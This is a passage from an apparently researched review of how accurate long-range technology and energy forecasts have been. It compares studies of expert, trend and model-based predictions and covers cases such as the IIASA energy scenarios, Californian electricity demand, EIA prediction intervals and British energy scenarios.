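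Results within the computing industry also vary with the type of question. In July 2026 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, scored its own one-year predictions from 2018 to 2024. It reported 75 per cent accuracy on products, adoption and company behaviour, 44 per cent on hardware and 38 per cent on investment. The failed predictions were often about particular deals. The samples are small, with only ten predictions in the best category, but they suggest that specific mergers are hard to predict even in a predictable industry.

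Experts have probably predicted information technology more accurately than other technologies. Three groups of researchers found this advantage in different collections of predictions, and steady cost trends are a plausible cause. Its size is much less certain because the questions were not matched for difficulty.

### Horizons, methods and rules for success

Fye and colleagues used a stricter rule than Albright or Kott and Perconti, counting a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. If somebody predicted in 1990 that a technology would appear in 2000, it had to appear between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. They add that Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts of more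 than 20 years as outliers, so the result is weak evidence about a 25-year horizon.

Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, then led the follow-up that Muehlhauser commissioned. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), she extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, mostly by governments and international bodies. The forecasts were for at least ten years ahead and covered population, economics, energy and natural resources as well as technology. She could verify 435 of them.

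| Collection | Predictions scored | Rule for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Judges' average rating means "came true" by 2000 | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working system exists anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Event within 30% of the horizon, or within the forecaster's own range | 35% |

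Kott and Perconti call their result far higher than the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found, but the two studies used different scoring rules. A 1996 report predicted armed drones by 2020, and the United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat in 2001. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, this prediction is a complete success. Under a rule that requires the right date, with 2020 as the predicted year, it would fail because the drones appeared before the accepted range of about 2013 to 2027.

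In Mullins's data, the success rate did not fall with the horizon. It was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent for the 260 forecasts of more than 20 years. The permitted error is three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine years either way for a 30-year forecast, so similar success rates do not mean that long forecasts were as precise as short ones. Fye and colleagues applied the same rule and did find a fall, possibly because they scored only technology. Nearly a third of Mullins's forecasts concerned population, which changes slowly, and 41 per cent of those succeeded. The rate was 31 per cent for energy (10 of 32 forecasts) and about 18 per cent for economic forecasts, which did worst.

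She also compared forecasting methods. The table leaves out two with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts verified | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in numerical data | 80 | 48% |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Numerical trends did significantly better than scenarios and expert opinion, but not significantly better than models. This is weak evidence about the methods, because the forecasts for each method came from only a few documents. All the trends described in words came from one NASA report, and almost all the expert opinions came from one 1964 study by RAND. The RAND experts often used vague language. Their predictions for 1984 also included a light, rocket-type weapon for soldiers, although armies had used the bazooka since 1942. Their low score may be due as much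 to poor questions as to their judgement.

Mullins concluded that every method beat a random guess, which she put at 21 per cent. She got this figure by assuming that an event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. The permitted window for a typical forecast is about 12 years, or about 20 per cent of that span. But nobody who knew anything about a technology would pick a year at random, and Muehlhauser finds the comparison unconvincing. Mullins's test also could not support her conclusion, because it could only show that a method was worse than guessing. Expert opinion scored below 21 per cent, though not by enough to rule out chance, and she counted this as a sign that it was better than guessing.

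The two studies also differ on what experts are good at. Fye and colleagues found that more expert forecasts eventually came true than forecasts from any other method, counting those that got the date wrong. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In Mullins's collection, only about a third of expert forecasts ever came true, compared with about two-thirds of those based on numerical trends.

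*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, even though some were more than eighty years old. General technical expertise made at most a small difference to accuracy, and expertise in the subject of the prediction made none. People who expected things to stay the same were right about as often as people who expected change.

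### Political forecasts with probabilities

Philip Tetlock's forecasters, unlike most of those above, gave a probability for each prediction. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

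They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50 per cent every time gives 0.25.

The table compares the forecasters with two baselines. The first predicts that nothing will change. The second assigns every case a probability equal to the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happened. The second baseline has an unfair advantage because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that share.

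| Subject and horizon | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

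Accuracy fell with the horizon for forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders, and about two and a half times as fast for borders. Part of the fall is unavoidable, because more events happen in 25 years than in five and the baselines get worse too, so it is more informative to compare the forecasters' error with the base rate's. On nuclear weapons at 25 years, experts' error was lower than the base rate's by about half and non-experts' by about a fifth. On borders, both groups' error was lower by about a third at ten years but only about an eighth at 25.

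Experts on nuclear weapons were better than non-experts at predicting which countries would become nuclear powers within 25 years. On average, experts gave a 72 per cent chance to countries that did and 9 per cent to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent. One forecaster in 1997 named South Asia and North Korea as the main dangers and expected outside pressure to limit nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. Expertise did not improve forecasts about borders, which is consistent with Wise's findings on technology.

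Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the experts' success rests on three countries. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid.

Two of their findings bear on infrastructure forecasts as well. Averaging the answers of several people improved accuracy, and it helped most at 25 years. Most forecasters who saw a real risk in the first five years also raised their estimates too little for longer periods. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

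1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41 per cent.

A planner who thinks another oil embargo is unlikely in the next five years could easily underestimate the chance of one during the life of a power station.

### Why existence says little about quantity

Kott and Perconti chose to score whether a system existed, not how many armies used it. They argue that wars and politics decide what armies buy and should be forecast separately. This approach makes sense for a laboratory deciding what to research, but a utility needs to know how many customers will use a technology and how much electricity each of them will need.

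Mullins uses flying cars to illustrate the difference between predicting that a technology will exist and predicting that it will be commonplace. The prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 was correct, because somebody had built one, but they were not commonplace by then, as others had predicted. Similarly, people in the mid-1970s who predicted that the United States would have nuclear power stations in 2000 were right, even though some of them expected at least four times too many.

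A prediction that a technology will exist comes true if one working machine is built anywhere. The number in use can still be anything from one to hundreds of millions, depending on the machine's price, the alternatives, the regulations and the choices of millions of buyers. The Australian forecast *Telecom 2000* correctly predicted that people would use mobile phones in 2000 but greatly underestimated how many. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* notes that the success of some technologies, such as wireless telephony, has surprised even their inventors. Wise found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less well than the technologies themselves.

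Forecasters can narrow the gap by predicting a level of use. The TechCast project asks experts when each technology will reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries. According to Kott and Perconti, its ten-year forecasts were off by an average of one to three years, though the project seems to have relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached that level. Even small errors can matter to planners. If adoption doubles every two years and arrives three years late, a company that built for 30 per cent of households will have customers in only about 11 per cent on the planned date.

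These success rates leave out technologies that emerged but that none of the forecasters had predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this and consider such omissions as serious as false predictions. A telephone company in 1975 could have been right about every service on its list and still have laid too little cable, because the list omitted the service that needed most of the capacity.

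## Tests of methods and institutions on the same target

Mullins could not compare forecasting methods fairly because predictions made by different methods came from different documents and covered different subjects. A forecaster who predicts a country's population will usually do better than one who predicts laser weapons, whatever methods they use. A fair comparison requires forecasts of the same quantity for the same year.

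The forecasts being compared must also start from the same date. After the oil embargo, Dupree cut his 1972 forecast of US energy use in 2000 by an amount equal to more than a quarter of actual use that year. Comparing a trend extrapolation from 1972 with an econometric model from 1979 therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of having seen the embargo.

Researchers can compare forecasting methods fairly over short horizons. *Forecasting electricity sales over the short term* compares several econometric and purely statistical methods, each fitted to household electricity sales in ten American states from 1962 to 1977 and tested on the next three years. Few researchers can wait 25 years for a result, so most look for published forecasts that happen to have the same target.

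### Assumptions and methods

In *Forecasting*, the political scientist Ascher (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of national trends in population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He compared forecasts of the same trend made at different times and by different methods.

He found that the choice of method mattered less than the core assumptions, meaning the forecaster's beliefs about the conditions in which the trend would develop. For energy, these include how fast the economy will grow and whether fuel will stay cheap. Forecasters use the method only to work out what follows from these assumptions. If two forecasters assume that the economy will grow by 4 per cent a year and that energy use will keep pace, both will expect energy use to multiply by about 2.7 in 25 years, whether they extend a line on graph paper or solve a hundred equations. A third who assumes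 2 per cent growth, with energy use again keeping pace, will expect it to multiply by about 1.6.

Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for the failure to replace core assumptions that have gone out of date, the fault already described in forecasts of oil prices and Danish road traffic. In the 1940s, for example, American demographers still expected the low birth rates of the Depression after the baby boom had begun. Such a mistake can spread to other fields, as when a utility planner with the newest model relies on a ten-year-old population projection to estimate the number of future customers.

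Forecasters in the 1960s underestimated how fast energy use would grow in Western Europe, the United States and Japan. According to Resources' *Energy the loss of innocence*, they expected growth of about 4 per cent a year in Western Europe, but it was 6.3 per cent. After ten years, that error makes a forecast 20 per cent too low. They expected 3 to 3.5 per cent in the United States, where growth was 4.2 per cent, and 7 to 10 per cent in Japan, where it was 12 per cent. By 1972, shortly before fast growth ended, American forecasters had accepted it as normal.

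Ascher's finding suggests that a planner should prefer a recent forecast to a sophisticated one. This is usually sensible, but recent events can also mislead forecasters, as the boom of the late 1990s misled the Energy Information Administration.

Ascher also warned against choosing a method by its past success. Craig and colleagues quote his complaint that there were "no decent guidelines for selecting the appropriate forecasting method". Researchers could show in hindsight which method would have suited a particular trend, but not which would suit the next one. He expected short-range forecasts to improve, but long-range ones to stay about as inaccurate because society changes quickly and unexpectedly.

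Method and assumption are not fully separate, however. Forecasters who extrapolate trends assume that past growth will continue, and they can do so without examining that assumption. Other methods require forecasters to state more of their beliefs, which makes mistakes easier for others to notice.

### Utility forecasts and Californian air conditioners

Huss compared the accuracy of American utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, when growth in electricity demand slowed sharply. Craig and colleagues report that he found econometric techniques did no better than trend extrapolation and judgement for any group of customers. Although including prices should have given econometric models an advantage while prices were rising, forecasters had to estimate the equations largely from years of cheap energy, and they still had to guess future prices and incomes.

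Huss's comparison of methods may not have been fair. *Analysis of Electric Utility Load Forecasting*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that many small utilities relied on trends while large ones used econometric and end-use models. A small utility can lose a tenth of its sales when one factory closes, so its demand may be harder to forecast. If Huss's sample followed the same pattern, equal errors do not prove that the methods were equally good. His data also cover only one decade, so they cannot test a forecast 25 years ahead.

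In another test, Huss found that combinations of statistical techniques outperformed each technique used alone. Averaging helps when errors differ. If one forecast is 10 per cent too high and another is 6 per cent too low, their average is only 2 per cent too high. But if the forecasts are 10 and 6 per cent too high because both forecasters expected the old growth rate to continue, the average is still 8 per cent too high. Averaging the forecasts of the early 1970s would have left most of their shared error in place.

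The California Energy Commission avoided that error by counting appliances. As mentioned earlier, the commission saw in the 1970s that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had an air conditioner. Its end-use reasoning multiplies three numbers:

electricity for cooling = households × share with air conditioning × electricity used per air-conditioned home.

Suppose the number of households grows by 2 per cent a year and the share with air conditioning rises from 25 to 95 per cent in 15 years. If each cooled home uses the same amount of electricity throughout, total use grows 5.1-fold, or about 11.5 per cent a year. In the next 15 years the share can rise only from 95 to 100 per cent, so total use grows at most 1.4-fold. A forecast that extended the earlier growth rate would be at least 3.6 times actual use. An econometric model could make the same mistake if it attributed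 the early growth to rising incomes and assumed incomes would keep rising.

The commission, unlike the state's utilities, correctly predicted that growth in electricity demand would slow. This is good evidence for end-use reasoning, but the two forecasts differed in more than method. The utilities published theirs before the embargo, while the commission did not open until 1975. The utilities also had a financial interest in forecasting high demand. And the commission's analysis fed into the state's efficiency standards, which reduced demand and so could help make its forecast come true.

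GAO found that the data for end-use models were expensive and slow to collect, though it said the method readily reflects changes in what drives consumption. Craig and colleagues write that engineers can be too optimistic about new devices, or so focused on improving old ones that they miss a new one. End-use models also can't count appliances that haven't been invented yet.

### A large model and a hand calculator

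From 1973 to 1980, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) ran an energy study that involved more than 140 scientists from 20 countries, took over 225 person-years and cost about $6.5 million. It produced a high and a low scenario for the world's energy supply up to 2030.

Will Keepin nearly reproduced the IIASA study's results with a hand calculator, as he explains in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983). The study's supply model calculated the cheapest way to meet a given demand. Its users entered the cost of each energy source and a ceiling on how much it could supply each year. Keepin took the demand for electricity and liquid fuels from the study, ranked the sources by cost, and used each one up to its ceiling before turning to the next.

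The table applies his procedure to an invented demand of 100 units of electricity. The ceilings are also invented, but the costs are IIASA's, in 1975 dollars for one kilowatt supplied for a year. When cheap uranium runs out, electricity from ordinary reactors costs $10 more. The cost of electricity from breeder reactors, which need much less uranium, stays the same.

| Source | Ceiling | Cost with cheap uranium | Output | Cost after it runs out | Output |
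|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 20 | $85 | 20 | $85 | 20 |
| Ordinary reactors | 60 | $136 | 60 | $146 | 20 |
| Breeder reactors | 60 | $143 | 20 | $143 | 60 |
| Coal | 60 | $152–154 | 0 | $152–154 | 0 |

A $10 change triples the output of breeder reactors because the model favours whichever source is cheaper, however small the difference. In IIASA's high scenario for a region made up mainly of Western Europe, Japan and Australia, the switch to breeders came in 2005. They were then about 2 per cent cheaper and grew as fast as their ceiling allowed.

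For the same region, Keepin's figures for oil, gas and coal matched the model's almost exactly. His electricity figures matched until about 2010, after which coal was phased out a little more slowly in the model than in his figures. In *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), Keepin wrote that several of the main results were input data that "pass through the models unchanged".

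The results were also sensitive to uncertain assumptions. IIASA's low scenario for Latin America classed 1.6 per cent of the region's uranium as cheap. Keepin calculated that raising this to 8.7 per cent would postpone the switch beyond 2030, and the region would build no breeders. Nobody could know uranium supplies or reactor costs that precisely. By 1982 the real cost of electricity from both coal and nuclear plants was already more than double the study's figures. Yet IIASA called its conclusions robust, including one that implied the world should open a nuclear plant every few days for fifty years.

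Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984). They argue that Keepin misunderstood the model's purpose, which was to keep a large set of assumptions consistent across seven world regions, not to forecast. In their view, the hard work was setting the ceilings, after which anyone could repeat the arithmetic. For coal, specialists had to consider how much each country could mine, how much others would export and how much the ports could handle. Häfele and Rogner add that consistency checks catch real mistakes. Keepin had suggested that a small rise in nuclear costs would let coal take over, but coal was already at its ceiling in the region he studied.

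The reply defends the model but supports much of Keepin's criticism. If most of the knowledge went into the ceilings, readers needed to see the evidence for them, and the study's own report called some of its assumptions "guesstimates". Each run of the supply model used about 1,600 constraints and 2,600 variables, which made the results look better founded than they were.

Keepin traced the source of IIASA's results but did not test their accuracy or examine how IIASA estimated demand. The breeder forecast has since failed, because no breeder reactor was supplying electricity in Western Europe or Japan in 2025. A simpler model with the same costs and ceilings would have failed in the same way. The useful part of Keepin's method for planners is the search for the few inputs that determine a model's results.

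### Experts and cost models

In an expert elicitation, specialists estimate a future value and give a range around it. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares such estimates with forecasts from four simple cost models, some based on time trends and others on Wright's law. It checks both kinds of forecast against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019, over horizons of up to ten years.

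The models' 90 per cent ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. The five-of-six result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if neither approach had any advantage, the models would still be closer for at least five of six independent technologies about 11 per cent of the time. These six were not independent either, since the same policies and market changes affected several of them. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns against concluding that models are generally better.

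Both approaches gave central estimates that were too high for five of the six technologies. Both can also fail on the same technology, as wind power shows. By 2019–20 its cost was below even the low figures to which specialists had given a 10 per cent chance in 2015. Extending the long-term record would also have missed much of the drop, because the cost of onshore wind power had fallen two to four times as much per doubling of production as that record suggested. In a later survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, specialists gave estimates for 2050, which will be a much longer test.

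Meng and colleagues also forecast the costs of ten technologies in 2030. The experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The models predicted lower costs than the experts did for technologies that factories can make in many small units, such as solar panels, and higher costs for the others.

Experts may do better if researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much builders must adapt them to each site. Researchers then project its costs from the past cost declines of technologies with similar ratings. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal power, 83 to 100 per cent of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. The researchers already knew those costs when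 they designed the test, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. Still, the approach suits new technologies with too little history to show a trend.

*The structure of technological learning* finds that projected costs for hydrogen electrolysers can differ widely at the same learning rate, partly because even a simple cost model requires the modeller to decide whether experience in one country lowers costs in another. Suppose costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, and world production doubles five times while one country's doubles twice. That country's costs fall by 67 per cent if it learns from the whole world's experience and by 36 per cent if it learns only from its own.

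### Who made the forecast

Craig and colleagues write that the sponsoring institution's outlook often influences a forecast too much. The Californian utilities and the railway promoters described earlier both stood to gain from high forecasts.

But forecasters' interests did not predict their accuracy well when they had the same target and the same starting year. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted reactors, overestimated total American energy use in 2000 by less than the Department of the Interior, which did not promote them. In 1976 the forecast by Lovins, a critic of nuclear power, was close to the actual figure, but so was the low end of the range from Weinberg's institute.

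An institution's interests seem to matter more when it forecasts the particular product it favours. Nuclear promoters greatly overestimated the number of reactors, and Lovins, a critic of nuclear power who promoted renewable energy, did the same for renewables.

Regulators have different incentives. People blame them for shortages, which may encourage high forecasts, and for the cost of unnecessary plants, which may encourage low ones. When California had power cuts in 2000 and 2001, many people accused its Energy Commission of failing to foresee the growth in demand. But the commission's review of its forecasts found that they had generally been too high, usually by 5 per cent or less. The shortage had other causes, including a dry winter, power station shutdowns and flaws in the new electricity market. Errors that small are a good record, but the commission was assessing its own forecasts,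 and they looked only a short way ahead.

Politicians can also create bias by choosing among honest forecasts. In April 1977 the CIA completed a secret study of world energy that happened to support President Carter's energy plan. The government quickly released most of it. Critics accused the CIA of tailoring its conclusions, but its analysts had not known that the president would use them. A month later an international group published a study warning of oil shortages, which Carter never cited.

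The survey by Greenberger and colleagues suggests that other experts could not identify the better studies. They called the specialists who favoured growth and nuclear power "traditionalists" and those who favoured conservation and renewable energy "reformists". The table gives each group's average grades, from A (best) to E, for six of the twelve energy studies that Craig and colleagues list.

| Study | Quality: traditionalists | Quality: reformists | Influence: traditionalists | Influence: reformists |
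|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Project Independence report | C | E | C | D |
| Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project | D | A− | A | A− |
| Lovins's soft path | E | A− | A | A− |
| Stobaugh and Yergin | D | A | A | A |
| Resources for the Future and Mellon | A | B− | D | E |
| Ford and Resources for the Future | A | A | D | C |

The Ford Foundation's project had called for energy conservation through regulation, and the specialists' grades for it followed their views on that policy. The two groups agreed much more closely about influence, where their grades for all twelve studies were within one letter of each other. The last two studies in the table earned high marks for quality from both groups but had little influence. Greenberger and colleagues thought uncontroversial work was less likely to attract attention.

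The specialists gave their grades nearly twenty years before 2000, so the survey does not test accuracy. It shows that they could not rank the studies neutrally at the time. If the specialists changed their minds about policy after reading good studies, then studies such as Lovins's should have earned at least moderate grades from both groups.

To rank institutions, researchers would need many forecasts of the same quantity from the same years, in which methods and starting information did not vary with the type of institution. Joskow (2003) did part of this in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, which checked two American energy studies from 1979 against what had happened by 2000. Both studies, the last two in the table, were connected with Resources for the Future, so comparing them cannot show whether independent institutes do better than regulators or companies. For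 California in the 1970s, the regulator and the utilities differed in method, starting date and financial interest at once. The bias of one type of institution may also change over time, since utilities had reasons to forecast high around 1970 and slightly low by 1990.

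## How forecasters tried to allow for breaks in trend

Many of the largest errors described so far followed a break in trend, a lasting change in a growth rate or relationship that the forecast relied on. These breaks had different causes, and forecasters could have known more about some of them beforehand than others.

| Type of break | Example | What forecasters could foresee | What they could not |
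|---|---|---|---|
| Price shock | The oil embargo of 1973 | A few producers could restrict supply | The date, and how far users would adapt |
| Saturation | Home air conditioning in the Sacramento valley | Growth in ownership had to end | How much each owner would use |
| Policy change | Efficiency standards and extended solar tax credits | Governments would pass new energy laws | Which laws, and when |
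| Physical limit | Chip voltages, which almost stopped falling by about 2005 | Voltages could not fall for ever | When heat would hold back clock speeds |
| New use | Internet traffic on telephone networks | Some new use might appear | What it would be and how fast it would grow |

Only saturation gave forecasters a usable clue to when a trend would break, because they could count the households that still had no air conditioner. The difference between foreseeing that a change could happen and foreseeing its date matters most for policy. In a review of its forecasts, the EIA listed laws that it said it could not have anticipated, including an appliance efficiency act of 1987 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. A forecaster in 1982 could hardly have predicted those particular acts, but could have expected more energy laws, because Congress had passed major ones throughout the 1970s.

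### Ranges around a forecast

A forecaster who thinks a break is possible but cannot predict when it will happen can publish a range instead of a single number. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, checked such ranges for more than 170 parts of the American energy sector and found that extreme errors were far more common than they would be under a normal distribution (a bell curve).

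In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) tested projections from the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook*, which published a low, a central and a high figure for each quantity. He assumed a 68 per cent chance that the actual value would fall between the low and high figures, which put each of them about one standard deviation from the centre. He then measured how many standard deviations the actual 1990 value lay from the central figure. The assumption was generous to the forecasters, since a higher probability would have made their errors look worse, though the EIA had not attached any probability to its ranges.

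He examined 544 projections made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. In 144 of them, about a quarter, the actual value was more than 100 standard deviations from the central figure. He left these out and fitted a curve to the remaining 400. The curve implies that about 70 per cent of those 400 actual values lay outside the stated range, and that about 35 per cent were more than three standard deviations from the central figure. A normal distribution would give 32 and 0.3 per cent. When the omitted cases are included, roughly four in five actual values fell outside the range, though this estimate depends on how well the curve fits.

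An error of 100 standard deviations need not be large in percentage terms. Suppose the central figure is 100, the low and high figures are 99.9 and 100.1, and the actual figure turns out to be 111. The forecast is only about 10 per cent too low, but the actual figure is 110 standard deviations away. Ranges like this can arise when a forecaster runs a model several times with different rates of economic growth. If growth hardly affects a quantity in the model, the low and high figures are almost the same, however uncertain the quantity really is.

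Forecasts made closer to 1990 were somewhat more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, so the actual figures fell outside them about as often. Ranges for broad sectors of the economy were no more reliable than those for narrow ones. Shlyakhter proposed multiplying a stated range by a safety factor taken from past errors. Under his curve for energy, to contain 95 per cent of actual figures a range has to be about nine times as wide as the published one, compared with twice as wide if errors followed a normal distribution.

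These horizons were only three to seven years. Shlyakhter and Kammen (1992), in *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development*, looked further ahead, using 69 estimates made up to 1989 of American energy use in 2000. They grouped the estimates by date and found that the disagreement within each group understated the error, since large errors were again more common than a normal distribution predicts. The test was provisional because 2000 had not yet arrived, so they used the average of eight estimates from 1990 in place of the actual figure.

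#### Building a range from past errors

An agency with a long record can ignore its own judgement of uncertainty and use its past errors instead. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested several ways of doing this on 18 quantities from the *Annual Energy Outlook*. Their most successful method has four steps:

1. Take every past edition and calculate the percentage error of each projection that has come due. For prices, where forecasts can be several times too high, use the logarithm of the error ratio.
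2. Group the errors by horizon, so that all the five-year errors are together, all the six-year errors, and so on.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of each group.
4. Draw a normal distribution with that standard deviation around the new forecast for the same horizon.

The standard deviation of the EIA's ten-year errors for electricity sales is 8.6 per cent. If the errors are normally distributed, 80 per cent of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations, or 11 per cent, of the centre. If the agency forecasts annual sales of 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours ten years ahead, the 80 per cent prediction interval runs from about 3,600 billion (4,000 ÷ 1.11) to about 4,500 billion (4,000 ÷ 0.89).

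To test the method fairly, Kaack and colleagues drew their first distributions from the record up to 2002 and applied them to editions from 2003 to 2014. They compared the results with the range between the EIA's highest and lowest scenarios in each edition, which on average contained only 14 per cent of the actual values. To compare whole distributions, they used a score that rewards placing probability close to the actual value and penalises needless width. The normal distribution based on past errors scored significantly better than the scenarios for nearly all of the 18 quantities and was the best of the four methods for nine of them.

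The normal distribution did well for Kaack and colleagues even though Shlyakhter had found that it understates extreme errors. This is partly because he took the standard deviation from the forecasters' own ranges, which were much too narrow, while they took it from real errors. Their score is also an average, so rare extreme errors have limited influence on it, though such errors still matter to a utility that could go bankrupt after just one.

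Kaack and colleagues also tested whether correcting a forecast for its past bias would improve it. For 16 of the 18 quantities, the correction made the forecast worse because the EIA's errors had changed direction. In the test years, assuming no change beat the EIA's central projection for ten quantities, including electricity sales. That assumption did well because demand had gone flat, and it would have done badly in the 1960s.

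All such intervals assume that future errors will resemble past ones, and a break in trend can make that assumption false. For example, an interval built from the EIA's small early errors for electricity sales would have given planners little warning of how far its 2002 edition would miss. The scenarios were also easy to beat, given how little they contained.

The record of forecast errors is also too short for a 25-year forecast. Kaack and colleagues had 19 errors for forecasts 12 years ahead but only one for 21 years ahead, so they stopped at 12 years. The EIA's figures stop at 15 years. For longer periods, a planner can use the random-walk formula for technology costs, or measure how much the quantity itself has changed over past periods of the same length. Kaack and colleagues found that the second method was often nearly as good as using forecast errors.

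A range that reflects the real uncertainty over 25 years may be very wide, and its usefulness depends on the decision. A highway engineer can use a range of 30 per cent if two lanes would be enough at both ends. A utility that learns demand could either fall by a fifth or double still does not know whether to build a power station, but it can at least see the risk of planning only for the central figure.

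### Scenarios

Herman Kahn, who co-wrote *The Year 2000*, brought the word "scenario" into forecasting from Hollywood. A scenario writer can describe what would happen if a trend broke without estimating how likely the break is. This makes it easier to discuss an event that most colleagues consider improbable.

The best-known example comes from Royal Dutch Shell. Craig and colleagues recount that a group under Pierre Wack began using scenarios in the 1960s to talk to Shell's managers about the future. The group pictured the company floating down a river of oil, where calm stretches stood for untroubled growth in production and rapids for technical, economic or political problems. The most important of these problems was the growing market power of a few producing countries, especially Saudi Arabia.

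According to Craig and colleagues, Shell's managers were more alert to such surprises when the embargo came in 1973, and the company could respond more readily. Their evidence is thin. They rely on two articles that Wack himself published in 1985, and they do not identify an investment that Shell changed or compare Shell with another oil company. The scenarios clearly described the right danger, but it is much harder to establish how much money they saved.

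Craig and colleagues also mention a 1990 scenario about terrorism in the Middle East that seemed remarkably prescient by 2002. But someone who writes many scenarios will sooner or later describe something that happens, and people are more likely to remember that scenario than the others. It is fairer to judge every scenario in a set.

#### Did British scenarios contain what happened?

*Energy scenario choices* (Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, 2016) is a review of twelve sets of British energy scenarios and forecasts published between 1978 and 2002. The researchers asked whether the sets included what actually happened, and whether the sets varied the factors that someone would choose to vary in hindsight.

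The first official document, in 1978, had a single forecast, which assumed economic growth of 2 per cent a year and rising energy prices, yet it claimed to cover "a wide range of possible futures". Critics replied with much lower figures. The International Institute for Environment and Development examined more than 400 uses of energy and argued that Britain could prosper for fifty years while using less energy than it did then. Friends of the Earth published scenarios with even lower energy use. Many people thought them extreme, but they came closer to actual demand than the government's revised projections of 1979.

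Seven of the twelve sets gave enough detail for a comparison of total energy demand, and actual demand fell within their combined range but outside the official projections of 1995 and 2000. In 1995 the government published six cases, with economic growth of 1.75, 2.25 or 2.75 per cent a year and oil at $10 or $20 a barrel. It expected them to "encompass the likely range of possible outturns", but they did not. British road traffic also fell outside the range forecast in 1989.

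Even the combined sets contained the right total partly for the wrong reasons. Trutnevyte and colleagues found that every exercise assumed steady economic growth, so none allowed for a recession like that of 2008, which cut energy demand substantially. None of the scenarios written in the 1980s and 1990s considered the privatisation of the gas and electricity industries, and hardly any considered the decline of heavy industry. The modellers had varied inputs such as growth rates and fuel prices, but not the structure of the industry.

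Forecasters also expected too much coal and too little gas. Engineers already knew how to generate electricity from gas, but the prevailing view in the 1980s was that it was too valuable to burn in power stations. Trutnevyte and colleagues use the term "unexpected knowns" for possibilities that forecasters knew about but dismissed. A 1982 model from the University of Birmingham was the exception. It included a scenario without nuclear power, in which gas made up the shortfall. Britain never gave up nuclear power, but it did start generating much more of its electricity from gas.

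The Birmingham team's scenarios also had the widest range of any single set, because the team borrowed high demand figures from the government and low ones from the government's critics. When the government revised its forecast in 1979, it responded to criticism, but its new range was much narrower than the range of views in the debate. Scenario writers who read and answer one another can correct mistakes, but they can also end up agreeing on the same few futures.

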